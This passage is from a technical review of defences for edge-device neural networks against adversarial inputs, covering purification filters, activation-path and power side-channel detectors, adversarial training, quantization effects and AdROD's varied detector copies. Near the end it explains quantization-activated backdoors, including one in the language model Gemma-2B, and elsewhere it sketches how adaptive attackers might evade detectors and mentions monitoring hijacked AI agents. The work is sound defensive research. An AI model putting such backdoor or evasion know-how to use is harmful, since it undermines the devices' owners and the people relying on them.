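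*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* presents AudioPure, a stronger filter for speech that uses a diffusion model to purify recordings before they reach any trained classifier. Under strong adaptive attacks on spoken commands, its accuracy was up to 20 points higher than that of existing methods. AudioPure needs far more computation than a weighted sum of 101 samples, so it is a better candidate for a phone or gateway than for the microcontroller in a voice-operated switch.

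## Detecting attacks from the model's internal activity or power use

A detector can monitor the model while it runs and, unlike a filter, leave the input unchanged. Suppose an altered photograph of a cat makes a model answer "truck". The answer looks normal, but some of the network's neurons, the units that each compute one number, may still respond to the cat's ears and fur, in a combination that real trucks rarely produce. A detector that has learned the network's usual activity when it answers "truck" can flag the difference.

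*Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties* presents an early detector that learned the usual outputs of hidden neurons from natural images alone, so it needed no examples of attacks. In *EMShepherd*, Ding, Gongye and colleagues describe another, Network Invariant Checking, which learns which neurons become active for each class and how strongly. They also note that some statistical detectors of this type are ineffective on more complex images. The computation required is a further obstacle on an edge device, because a network can produce millions of internal values for every input.

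### Ptolemy: comparing paths through the network

Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Ptolemy*, tried to reduce that cost by designing the detector, its compiler and the accelerator together.

A neuron's output combines contributions from neurons in the previous layer. Ptolemy starts from the neuron for the winning label, ranks the contributions to it, and selects just enough of the largest to reach a chosen share of the total. In one example the output is 0.46 and the share is 60%, so the selected contributions must add up to at least 0.276. The two largest add up to 0.3, so Ptolemy marks the two neurons they came from as important. It repeats this for each important neuron, layer by layer, back to the input. All the important neurons form the input's path, which takes one bit per neuron to store.

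Before deployment, Ptolemy merges the paths of each class's correctly labelled training images, so the class path contains every neuron that was important for at least one of them. This path hardly grows after about 100 images. For AlexNet, an early eight-layer image classifier, the paths of ten random ImageNet classes were only 36% alike on average. At run time, Ptolemy compares the new input's path with that of the predicted class. A set of 100 decision trees then uses the similarity to classify the input as adversarial or benign, which takes about 2,000 operations.

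Finding the path is the expensive part. In software alone, it added about 15 times AlexNet's own running time and 51 times that of the deeper ResNet50. Gan and colleagues found several ways to save work:

- The forward variant picks the largest outputs of each layer as soon as the layer finishes. The compiler can then schedule this work while the accelerator computes the next layer.
- Comparing each contribution with a fixed threshold avoids sorting, and the accelerator stores one bit instead of a whole number.
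- The variants that still sort recompute the few contributions they need, fewer than 5%, instead of storing them all.

The accelerator needs a small addition to each multiplying unit, circuits for sorting and merging, and 96 KB of extra memory, which together enlarge it by 5.2%. The table shows total delay and energy as multiples of their values for ordinary inference.

| Variant | AlexNet delay | AlexNet energy | ResNet18 delay | ResNet18 energy |
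|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, sorting | 12.3 | 7.7 | 195.4 | 105.9 |
| Backward, sorting in half the layers | 1.7 | 1.4 | 47.3 | 36.1 |
| Backward, fixed threshold | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Forward, fixed threshold | 1.02 | 1.16 | 2.1 | about 2 |

The often-quoted 2% overhead applies to the fastest variant on AlexNet. On ResNet18, the same variant more than doubles the delay, because a deeper network has a larger number of important neurons to find. A model that normally takes 40 ms would take 84 ms with the fastest variant and almost eight seconds with the slowest.

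The most resource-intensive variant had an average area under the curve of 0.94 on AlexNet across five attacks. This score is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The least resource-intensive variant scored 0.03 below an earlier detector called EP, while the others scored up to 0.02 above it. On a camera, a detector scoring 0.94 could still miss many attacks. If the suspicion scores of harmless and attacked inputs followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 45% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

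Restricting the most resource-intensive variant to AlexNet's last three layers left accuracy virtually unchanged, with 1.1 times the delay and energy use of ordinary inference. That looks like a better trade-off than using the least resource-intensive variant, at least on this network.

Gan and colleagues also attacked their own detector, Ptolemy, by changing an image until the activity it caused in the network resembled that of a harmless image from another class. Ptolemy still detected these inputs, but less reliably as the attack matched more layers. An attacker does not need to match every neuron's value, because Ptolemy checks only which neurons are important. A more direct attack might therefore do better, but Gan and colleagues left the search for one to future work.

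The delay and energy figures come from a simulated accelerator, and no commercial one appears to offer this kind of path recording. A builder who has the model can still approximate the forward variant by declaring the last few layers as extra outputs and comparing their values with thresholds in software. AlexNet's last three layers receive about 17,400 values in total, so the comparisons would take negligible time next to the network's roughly 700 million multiplications. The builder would need to test the accuracy and total delay on the device.

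### AdvScan: reading the power supply

A chip's power use depends partly on its data. The part that comes from switching is roughly:

**P = α · C · V² · f**

Here C is the capacitance of the circuits, V the voltage, f the clock frequency and α the share of the circuitry that switches in each cycle. Different neuron values flip different bits, which changes α slightly.

Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, use this effect to protect a model that the device's owner cannot open, such as one that a supplier ships as a sealed program. The owner places a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line and measures the voltage across it, which rises and falls with the current. AdvScan then works as follows:

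1. Before deployment, the owner runs about 100 harmless inputs from each class and records the power trace, a series of voltage readings, while the model's final layer runs.
2. A filter keeps only the part of each trace near one frequency, 26.25 MHz.
3. AdvScan picks one trace at random as the class's template and calculates how closely each of the others correlates with it. These similarity values show how much harmless traces normally vary.
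4. For each new input, AdvScan records one trace, filters it and compares it with the template for the class that the model predicted. It flags the input if the similarity is too unusual.

Paul and Zuzak judge "too unusual" with a one-sample t-test:

**t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n)**

Here x̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the n similarity values for harmless inputs, and μ₀ is the new input's similarity. The test converts t into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. AdvScan flags the input if p is below 10⁻⁵.

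Copying this formula is risky because it tests whether the average of the harmless values equals μ₀, and most individual harmless traces differ from that average. With n = 100, dividing s by √n makes the denominator a tenth of s, so a trace about half a standard deviation from the average would raise an alarm. If the values follow a bell curve, that would flag about 64% of harmless inputs, which doesn't fit the reported results. The usual formula for judging one new value divides by s · √(1 + 1/n) instead, so a trace would have to lie about 4.7 standard deviations from the average to raise an alarm.

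### The results, and why one trace was enough

Paul and Zuzak tested three small models on two microcontrollers, an STM32F303RC and an STM32L562RE. They attacked the models with FGSM, PGD and three versions of Carlini-Wagner, at several strengths.

| Model and task | Tests per chip | Missed on STM32F303RC | Missed on STM32L562RE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 46,000 | 4 | 2 |
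| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 pictures | 46,000 | 7 | 3 |
| DS-CNN, spoken keywords | 67,200 | 15 | 9 |

Across 318,400 tests, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. Paul and Zuzak do not state how many of the inputs were harmless. If half were, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 1 in 53,000. At that rate, a camera running at 30 frames per second could raise 49 false alarms a day. Even a correctly working threshold of 10⁻⁵ would produce about 26 a day. That threshold is much better suited to a device that makes one decision per second, where it would produce about one false alarm a day.

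The threshold also depends on the values following a bell curve even far from its centre. Paul and Zuzak checked the shape with 100 values per class, which is far too few to show how often a 1-in-100,000 value occurs.

In Paul and Zuzak's first experiment, single traces from harmless and attacked images looked nearly identical. The difference became clear only after they averaged 150 traces of each kind, which reduces random noise by a factor of about 12 (√150). A real attacker may send an adversarial input only once, so a detector can't rely on averaging.

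The filter reduces noise in place of averaging. It keeps only a 20 kHz band around 26.25 MHz, where all the traces had a peak that Paul and Zuzak attribute to the chip's own activity. Their external converter takes 105 million samples a second, so it can record frequencies up to 52.5 MHz. If noise were spread evenly over that range, the filter would leave 1/2,625 of the noise power, making the noise amplitude about 51 times smaller. Recording only the final layer also helps, because the effects of an attack tend to build up from layer to layer.

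### Hardware, sampling and computation

On a microcontroller that draws 20 mA, the 10-ohm resistor would lower the supply voltage by only 0.2 V and waste only 4 mW. It would not work on a larger board. A Raspberry Pi 5 drawing 7.2 W at 5 V takes 1.44 A, and at that current the resistor alone would need 14.4 V. A lower resistance would solve this but give a weaker signal.

Sampling is the harder requirement. To record a 26.25 MHz signal directly, a converter must take more than 52.5 million samples a second, but the converters built into the two microcontrollers take just over 5 million. At that speed the signal appears at a false, lower frequency, mixed with noise from other frequencies. Paul and Zuzak present a version that runs entirely on the chip but do not explain how it handles this problem. A builder should reproduce that version's accuracy before designing a product without the external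 converter.

One trace of 5,000 samples takes 10 KB of memory, and templates of the same size for ten classes would take another 100 KB. The calculation takes about 1.65 ms on the chip. If a second microcontroller does it instead, the total delay is 13 ms over a fast SPI connection, 228 ms over I²C and 871 ms over a slow serial line, most of it spent sending the trace. Paul and Zuzak calculated these transfer times rather than measured them.

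They report that the model itself runs in 0.96 ms, which is about 69,000 clock cycles at the STM32F303RC's top speed of 72 MHz. ResNet-20 needs around 40 million multiplications, so the figure presumably applies to a much smaller model or a single layer. With a larger model, the extra 1.65 ms would be a smaller share of the total running time.

The device can hold back each answer until AdvScan has checked it, or act immediately and let AdvScan flag any attack afterwards. Acting immediately adds almost no delay, but a door lock, for example, may have opened by the time AdvScan flags the attack.

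The recording also has to start at the right moment. In the experiments, a trigger signal marked when the final layer ran, but the owner of a sealed model may be unable to add one. Paul and Zuzak suggest instead finding the layer by its recurring pattern in a longer trace. A filter this narrow takes roughly 50 microseconds to respond, about as long as the whole external recording, so small timing errors could affect the result.

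### What the AdvScan tests leave open

Paul and Zuzak tested an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold. This attacker starts with a strong change to the image and weakens it until AdvScan no longer raises an alarm. By that point, the model had returned to the right answer in all 500 runs of each attack. But the attacker only weakened the change, and never searched for one that produces both a wrong answer and a normal trace.

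Such a search might not require measuring power. AdvScan records power use only in the final layer, where it depends on the values that enter the layer. An attacker with the model's weights could use the method Gan and colleagues tried on Ptolemy to make those values resemble the ones from a harmless image of the target class. If they match closely, the power trace should match too. Ding and colleagues consider adaptive attacks on such physical signals "extremely hard", but other researchers have written working malware that evades a side-channel monitor, which measures signals such as power use or radio emissions.

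Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that ageing and other long-term changes can cause false alarms, and recommend re-recording the baseline from time to time. They did not test how often this is needed or how temperature changes affect the detector. An owner who recalibrates in the field also has to be sure that the inputs used for the new baseline are harmless.

Related work suggests that the effect of temperature should be tested properly. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used radio receivers to monitor a computer running an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. The system detected every hijacked task in its main test, with a false-alarm rate of 1.16%, but it corrected for temperature. In some experiments, heat and shifts between runs affected the signal more than differences between tasks did. Part of the signal in one frequency band also came from the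 processor changing its clock speed.

AdvScan worked on two types of chip, but each had its own baseline. The experiments also do not show whether a baseline from one board works on another of the same type. To be safe, a manufacturer could calibrate each unit, which would take about 1,000 inferences for a model with ten classes.

The experiments also don't cover harmless inputs that differ from the baseline, such as a dim photograph or an unfamiliar accent. Harmless inputs that the model gets wrong may also raise alarms. If a model mistakes a cat for a dog, its internal activity may not look like that of a typical dog picture. Ding and colleagues expected their detector to do worse on shirts, which their model often confused with other clothes. A builder should therefore include harmless inputs that the model gets wrong in the tests, and count those alarms separately because they may be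 useful warnings of a wrong answer.

### Detectors that use radio signals or processor counters

Ding and colleagues built EMShepherd, a detector that picks up a chip's radio emissions with a probe and so needs no resistor in the circuit. They tested it on an accelerator built from reprogrammable hardware. The detector splits each recording into segments and converts them into images that show how the frequencies change over time. Neural networks then predict the input's class from those images. Predictions from the best segment were right 70% of the time, and those from some segments were no better than chance. A final network learns which combinations of predictions are normal for each class and flags inputs that produce other combinations.

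EMShepherd detected over 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, and 10% would be far too high for continuous video. The set-up also included a laboratory oscilloscope, so it is better suited to testing a design than to protecting thousands of installed devices.

Software can sometimes get a similar signal without extra equipment. Many processors count events such as memory accesses, and *AdvHunter* (2024) uses these counts to detect adversarial inputs while seeing only the model's final label. Paul and Zuzak list its accuracy as 98.74%. *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring* applies the idea to a graphics chip's performance indicators. Both methods rely on software to read the counters, so an attacker who has taken over the operating system could falsify the readings. Other programs also affect some counters.

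### Choosing by what the builder can reach

A builder who has the model file should first try detecting attacks from the activity in the model's last few layers. This requires no new hardware, and the builder can test it against adaptive attacks in software before trying it on the device. If the accelerator doesn't output that activity, a small stand-alone detector such as RobustEdge's is an alternative.

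Only a company that designs its own accelerator or builds one from reprogrammable hardware can use Ptolemy's full design. Even then, it should simulate its own network first, because the delay added by the lowest-overhead variant ranged from 2% to 110% across just two networks.

Power monitoring is one of the few options when the model is sealed and the builder controls only the circuit board. It is best suited to a microcontroller that runs one fixed model, makes few decisions and has a harmless fallback. For example, a voice-operated switch could delay each command by a few milliseconds and, if the monitor raises an alarm, ask the user to repeat it. Phones are a poor fit because app developers cannot add a resistor to measure current, and many other programs affect the phone's power use.

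## Training a more robust model and then quantizing it

A developer who can train the model can use adversarial training, which teaches the model to produce correct outputs for attacked inputs. This defence needs no filter or detector on the device. Most edge devices then run a quantized copy of the model, and researchers disagree about whether quantization itself makes a model harder to attack.

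Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve this problem:

**minimize over θ: average of [ maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]**

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, x is a training input, y is its correct label and L is the loss. The inner part finds the allowed change d to x that gives the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimize the average of that loss over the training data.

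Nobody can find the perturbation that most increases a large network's loss exactly, so developers usually approximate it with PGD. The training software has to compute new attacks for every batch of images because each weight update changes the model.

### Where the cost appears

Adversarial training adds no delay on the device because it changes the values of the weights but not their number. But it slows training. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes 11 forward and backward passes instead of one, so a ten-hour training run could take 110 hours. Free adversarial training shortens this by computing the gradients for the weights and the input in the same backward pass. It repeats each batch several times, which strengthens the attack, and goes through the data set fewer times to compensate.

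The second drawback is lower accuracy on clean images. Wu and colleagues compared AdROD, which generates new models for every frame, with two hardened versions of a small YOLO object detector. They trained one version on patches attached to stop signs and the other on patches attached to people. Each scored 53.9% on clean images, compared with 56.2% for the ordinary model.

Small networks can lose much more accuracy. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) hardened three networks that fit on microcontrollers. After quantization to 8 bits, the hardened version of a person-detection network correctly classified 78.5% of clean images, compared with 91.0% for the ordinary version. The figures were 81.8% and 87.5% on CIFAR-10, and 96.0% and 97.0% for coffee plant diseases. A larger network might recover the lost accuracy, but it would add the delay that adversarial training is supposed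 to avoid.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well the protection works against attacks not used in training. The table gives success rates for patch attacks on their stop-sign version, so lower is better.

| Attacked object | Ordinary model | Model trained on stop-sign patches |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (four attacks) | 37.5–85.1% | 9.3–19.0% |
| Traffic light (two attacks) | 44.3–72.9% | 23.4–48.3% |
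| Car (two attacks) | 86.8–91.3% | 50.4–61.4% |
| Person (two attacks) | 58.7–68.5% | 64.6–67.6% |

The training gave some protection to cars and traffic lights, but almost none to people. A square patch on a person succeeded more often against this version than against the ordinary model (64.6% compared with 58.7%). Despite its excellent results on stop signs, this version would be the wrong choice for the delivery robot, which has to stop for people.

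### Training against patches

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, designed a form of adversarial training for patches and printed clothing. For each training image, the software does the following:

1. It chooses about half of the objects and places a square patch at a random position on each. If the position were fixed, the model could learn to find objects by looking for the patch.
2. It divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the 32 with the largest average gradient, where a change does most harm.
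3. It adds a faint change of up to 4/255 to the whole image.

Li and colleagues then tested how well an object detector called Faster R-CNN found people. All the attacks were adaptive. Scores are average precision.

| Defence | Clean photographs | Patch | Patterned clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Segment-and-Complete | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
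| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training, faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The filters gave almost no protection against adversarial clothing, which covers far more of a person than a patch does. PBCAT held up fairly well, though it wasn't trained on any such clothing. A model trained on patches alone scored 35.4% against the patch attack, slightly worse than no defence, and adding the faint noise to the training raised this to 72.8%.

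PBCAT's benefit depends heavily on the object detector. Against the patch attack, it raised the score of DN-DETR from 2.4% to 56.3%, but that of FCOS only from 53.9% to 58.0%.

PBCAT also presents an obstacle for edge devices because it starts from a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from an image) that has already had adversarial training on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found no such backbone for current YOLO models, so they left those models out. Wu and colleagues chose YOLO for its efficiency, but a builder who wants a hardened YOLO model may have to train the backbone first. The PBCAT experiments also did not cover quantized models.

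PBCAT took 44 hours to train Faster R-CNN on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training with faint noise only. If each card drew 350 W, the 44 hours used about 123 kWh. The phone filter in the earlier example, at 0.06 J per frame and ten frames a second, would use the same energy in about 8,600 days on one device, or nine days on a thousand. For a product with many units, even long training can therefore use less energy than running a low-power filter on every device.

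### What rounding does to a small change

In a simple form of 8-bit quantization, the device represents each number as a whole number from −128 to 127 times a fixed step. For example, if the step is 0.02 and an activation (a value passed from one layer of the network to the next) is 0.507, dividing the activation by the step gives 25.35. This rounds to 25, so the device uses 25 × 0.02 = 0.50.

| Attacker's effect on the activation | Value before rounding | Value after rounding | Change after rounding |
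|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.507 | 0.50 | – |
| +0.002 | 0.509 | 0.50 | 0 |
| +0.004 | 0.511 | 0.52 | +0.02 |

Rounding removes the smaller change, while the larger one crosses a rounding threshold and becomes five times as big. But if the starting values are evenly spread, a change of 0.004 crosses a threshold for only one in five of them. The average change over many activations is still 0.004, so rounding makes an attack more erratic but no weaker on average.

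Quantization rounds a network's values, which makes adversarial inputs harder to find. Some attacks estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and comparing the outputs. In a quantized network, the output may stay the same or jump, and neither result gives a useful estimate. This is a form of gradient masking, in which an attack fails to find adversarial inputs even though they exist.

### Does quantization protect a model?

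Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, studied networks quantized to 1 to 4 bits. On CIFAR-10, a 1-bit network kept 66% accuracy under FGSM, while the full-precision network kept 12%. Under the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, the figures were 11% and 3%. The ZOO attack, which estimates gradients from the outputs, left a 4-bit network at 73% accuracy but reduced the full-precision one to zero. When the researchers quantized only the weights, ZOO again reduced accuracy to zero. They concluded that quantization offers no robust protection and that rounding the activations causes gradient masking.

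Costa and Pinto tested three image models for microcontrollers in 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions. They used ten attacks and followed the quantization rules of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a runtime for these chips. One of the attacks, Square Attack, tries random squares of changed colour and keeps those that push the model towards a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the 32-bit model's accuracy to 6.1% but left the 8-bit model's at 82.3%. Costa and Pinto concluded that 8-bit models are generally more robust, because a typical image must be changed more before the model mislabels it.

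Their other results undermine that explanation. When they ran Square Attack on the 32-bit model and gave the resulting images to the 8-bit model, the 8-bit model's accuracy fell to 29.9%. Images from AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, reduced it to 9.8%. An attack run directly on the 8-bit model needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.38, compared with 0.19 on the 32-bit model. Yet AutoAttack's images differed from the originals by only 0.17 and fooled the 8-bit model almost as often. The direct attack had therefore missed small changes that could fool the model. Costa and Pinto also report signs of gradient masking.

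Some attacks transferred badly. The 8-bit model correctly labelled 78.4% of images from DeepFool, which stops as soon as a label changes. But the 16-bit model, which has far finer steps, also correctly labelled 46.1%. When an image has only just changed label, any small difference between models can easily change it back, so this result is little evidence of how well quantization protects against an attacker who goes slightly further.

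Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, argue that earlier tests made quantized models look safer than they are because the attacks were unsuited to them. Their attacker sends 50,000 images to the device, records the labels, trains a full-precision substitute on them and runs PGD on the substitute. With changes of up to 8/255, the resulting images reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit CIFAR-10 model from 85.3% to 38.0%. The attack did less damage to a model that detects people, whose accuracy fell from 86.1% to 75.7%. Sending the queries would take about half an hour on the fastest of three microcontroller boards and 3.4 hours on the slowest.

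Huckelberry and colleagues' attack did about as much damage to full-precision models as to quantized ones, so their results don't support their claim that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. They base the claim on other attacks doing better against full-precision models, but those figures come from Costa and Pinto, who allowed changes of different sizes. The attacker also needs images like those used in training and a way to bypass the sensor and feed them directly to the model. Someone who has extracted the model file could skip the queries and convert the model back into a form that supports gradients, as Zhou, Gao and colleagues did with Android models.

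*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between 32-bit and 8-bit models under attack. It tests two models that classify imagined movements from recordings of brain activity. Rehman and Shafique built a simulated 8-bit version of each model that still supports gradients, so they could run PGD on it properly. Under attack, one model was 22.8% accurate in 32 bits and 22.6% in 8 bits, and the other was 42.4% accurate in 32 bits and 42.1% in 8 bits.

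| Test | Attack | 32-bit accuracy | 8-bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and Pinto, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack, run on each model | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| Costa and Pinto, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack, run on the 32-bit model | 6.1% | 29.9% |
| Costa and Pinto, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, run on the 32-bit model | 7.1% | 9.8% |
| Huckelberry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD, run on a substitute | 40.2% | 38.0% |
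| Huckelberry and colleagues, person detection | PGD, run on a substitute | 74.4% | 75.7% |
| Rehman and Shafique, brain signals | PGD, run on each model | 22.8% | 22.6% |

The large advantage for 8 bits appears only when the attack has to search through the rounding, and it disappears when the attacker uses a model with usable gradients. Costa and Pinto found that the gradients of the 32-bit and 8-bit versions of two models pointed in unrelated directions, while Rehman and Shafique found them almost identical. Costa and Pinto's measurement may be unreliable, because it also showed unrelated gradients for 16-bit models, even though PGD images from the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model worked equally well on the 16-bit one.

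Quantization may slow down an attacker who has only the device and no suitable images for training a substitute model, but a builder should not rely on it against anyone better equipped.

### From the hardened model to the file that ships

The order of work is to train, harden, quantize, convert and then test:

1. Train an ordinary model and record its accuracy on clean inputs, as a baseline.
2. Harden it against the attacks in the threat model.
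3. Quantize it, using typical inputs to choose the steps. If accuracy falls too far, quantization-aware training can help by simulating the rounding while the model learns. It also changes the weights, so it should include attacked inputs.
4. Convert the result to the format of the inference runtime.
5. Test that exact file on the device, with the app's own resizing and scaling.

Hardening a model before quantizing it works reasonably well. Costa and Pinto counted a defence as successful if an attack reduced accuracy by less than 20 percentage points. Every defence that succeeded on a 32-bit model also succeeded on its quantized versions. Quantizing the models hardened with PGD reduced their clean accuracy by at most about 0.4 points. One training method protected 8-bit models against a version of Square Attack but not the 32-bit ones. In such a case, the apparent protection may be partly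 gradient masking.

The final test should therefore combine attacks computed on the 32-bit model and on a simulated 8-bit copy with attacks that query the shipped file. An input counts as safe only if the shipped file classifies it correctly under every attack. For Costa and Pinto's undefended CIFAR-10 model, a builder who ran only the direct Square Attack would report 82.3% accuracy under attack, although the true figure is at most 9.8%.

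Tests before quantization can miss other losses. *Recti-Q* (2026) compared models before and after quantizing their weights to 4 bits. Results on the standard test images changed little, but one model lost 4 points on sketches, which differ from the training images. A camera that has to work in fog or at night needs similar tests on its final quantized model.

Conversion can also change a model's speed. Rehman and Shafique converted their models for a Jetson Orin Nano and found that predictions on the device matched those in simulation for 95–98% of inputs. But the 8-bit version of one model took about twice as long to run as the 32-bit version, while the other model became 26% faster. In the model that slowed down, one layer still ran in 32 bits, and the runtime kept converting data between formats.

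### Backdoors that quantization activates

A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker trains into a model. The model works normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Some backdoors become active only after the full-precision model is quantized. This is possible because common quantization tools round predictably, so an attacker who controls the training can anticipate the rounded weights.

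Builders who start from downloaded weights are exposed to this attack, and normal testing will not reveal it. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) demonstrated it with the standard TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile conversion tools. Scans of the full-precision model found nothing, but the trigger worked nearly 100% of the time after conversion. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) replicated the attack with over 90% success at 8 bits. Accuracy on clean images looks normal both before and after conversion, so comparing the two versions' outputs on those images does not reveal the backdoor either.

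Language models are vulnerable as well. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) tested a small model, Gemma-2B, that an attacker had trained to insert a chosen keyword. The keyword appeared in 0.07% of answers at full precision and 92.9% after quantization to 8 bits, without any trigger in the question.

Their defence, QVec, moves each weight slightly away from the value it would round to, then quantizes again:

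**W′ = W − α · (Q(W) − W)**

Here W is the original weight, Q(W) is its rounded value and α sets the size of the correction. With a step of 0.02, a weight of 0.507 normally rounds down to 0.50. If α is 0.5, the corrected weight is 0.5105, which rounds up to 0.52. The correction changes the rounding only for weights near the midpoint between two steps. The builder chooses α by checking accuracy on clean inputs and needs neither the trigger nor any retraining.

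QVec reduced one attack's success rate on an 8-bit image classifier from 98.24% to 0.14%. Results were less consistent for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. On CIFAR-10, attacks still succeeded 0.1–5% of the time at 8 bits and 9–18% at 4 bits. QVec is not designed to defend against ordinary backdoors, which work at full precision, or against quantization tools that an attacker has altered.

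Scanning only the quantized model is not enough either. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five defences on image classifiers with an ordinary backdoor. Only Neural Cleanse detected it at full precision, and none detected it at 8 bits, although the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse uses gradient-based optimization to search for possible triggers, so it may have failed because the 8-bit models lacked usable gradients. A builder can restore the gradients by loading the rounded weights into a 32-bit copy of the model, but scanning that copy is also unreliable. Pandey and Ye simulated 4-bit models this way, and Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier but missed it in a CIFAR-10 classifier.

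The builder should get the weights from a trusted source, scan both the original model and a 32-bit copy of the quantized one, and record the quantization tool and its settings. Changing any setting later produces a different model, which needs the same tests.

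## Running a costly defence only when something looks wrong

Protecting a model against attacks it was not trained on usually takes more computation than a device can spare on every frame. A compromise is to run only the ordinary model until something looks wrong. AdROD, the defence for driverless cars by Wu and colleagues, has one mode that does this and another that runs the full defence continuously, so its results show both the savings and the drawbacks of waiting for a trigger.

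### How AdROD varies the model

An attacker designs a patch around the weights of one model, so AdROD uses several models at once. While the car is driving, it generates new copies of its object detector, each with slightly different weights. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns a list of random numbers into the weights for one copy. A well-informed attacker could know every part of the defence except these numbers.

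Generating every weight of a small YOLO object detector would take a hypernetwork with 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector itself. AdROD keeps the original weights and generates only a small update for each layer:

**Θ′ = Θ + B · A**

Here Θ is the layer's original table of weights, B is a table with four columns and A is a table with four rows. For a layer with 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights, B and A together contain 2,048 numbers. This reduces the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters.

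Training uses only ordinary images and takes about ten hours on one graphics card. It rewards copies for finding objects correctly and penalizes them for having similar weights. Pushing the weights further apart eventually stops helping and makes the copies less accurate, so AdROD also shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image, in an order set by the same random numbers. The copies learn to work with their own shuffled images, but a patch designed to fool the original model is scrambled differently for each copy.

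Wu and colleagues tested the two kinds of variation separately on stop signs with a patch. They used ten copies and accepted an object if any copy found it. The clean score is again mean average precision.

| Version | Attack success | Clean score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 72.8% | 56.2% |
| Ordinary model with shuffled pixels | 83.4% | 13.2% |
| Copies with varied weights | 61.3% | 54.4% |
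| Copies trained on shuffled pixels | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Copies with both | 19.5% | 42.4% |

Shuffling makes an unprepared model worse in every respect. With both kinds of variation, attack success falls by almost three-quarters, but the clean score drops by 13.8 points. Part of that loss comes from accepting a detection from any of the ten copies, so their false detections add up.

The always-on mode recovers most of the loss by using disagreement between the copies. The copies tend to give similar results for a false detection, but a patch tends to fool only some of them. AdROD therefore keeps the confident detections, plus the ten doubtful ones that the copies disagree about most, and merges them with the ordinary model's results. The clean score rises to 54.1%, 2.1 points below the ordinary model's, and attack success stays at 19.5%. An adaptive attacker who optimized the patch against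 generated copies raised attack success to at most 25.7%.

### Always on or on demand

In the always-on mode, each copy takes 1.148 times the ordinary model's running time, made up of 0.169 for generating weights, 0.041 for shuffling and 0.938 for running the model. Running the ordinary model and merging the results adds 1.63.

When idle, the on-demand mode uses 1.03 times as much computation as the ordinary model, with the extra 0.03 going to the trigger. When active, it runs the copies one after another, at 1.21 times the ordinary model's computation each, and stops once it finds the missing object. The table gives the results on a Jetson AGX Xavier, with the delays and the last row's frame rate calculated from the other figures.

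| Mode | Cost | Frames/s | Delay per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on, ten copies | 10 × 1.148 + 1.63 = 13.11 | 5.4 | 185 ms |
| On demand, idle | 1.03 | 68.7 | 15 ms |
| On demand, average under attack | 5.08 | 13.9 | 72 ms |
| On demand, all ten copies | 10 × 1.21 + 1.03 = 13.13 | 5.4 | 186 ms |

These frame rates imply that the ordinary model takes 14.1 ms per frame, or runs at 70.7 frames a second. Wu and colleagues also give 66.9 frames a second, but that would make the ordinary model slower than the idle mode, which does more work.

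The average of 5.08 corresponds to about 3.3 copies per frame. It meets the 100 ms deadline that Wu and colleagues use for driving, but the worst case takes nearly twice the allowed time. Four copies take 83 ms, and five take just over 100 ms.

If the board has nothing else to do, a slow defence that is always on may be safer than a faster one that runs on demand. In a driving simulator, a car had to halt at a stop sign with a patch on it. With the defence always on, the car never missed the sign at speeds up to 40 km/h, even when object detection ran at only five frames a second. With the defence on demand, it occasionally missed the sign at 40 km/h, and did so more often at five to ten frames a second.

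### What sets off the trigger

The on-demand mode tracks each object with a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts an object's next position from its earlier positions and speed. Objects normally leave the picture gradually, by shrinking into the distance, passing behind something or sliding out of view. If an object vanishes without shrinking first, AdROD puts it on a watch list and keeps predicting its position. If the ordinary model finds the object again within three frames, AdROD treats the gap as a normal mistake. Otherwise, it starts generating copies and accepts only detections that match the predicted position.

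Waiting longer before running the defence prevents needless activations but gives the attack more time. The attack success rates below come from a test with a printed patch on a private road. The distances are how far a car travels at 40 km/h during the wait.

| Frames waited | Attack success | Distance at 20 frames/s | Distance at 5 frames/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 0.6 m | 2.2 m |
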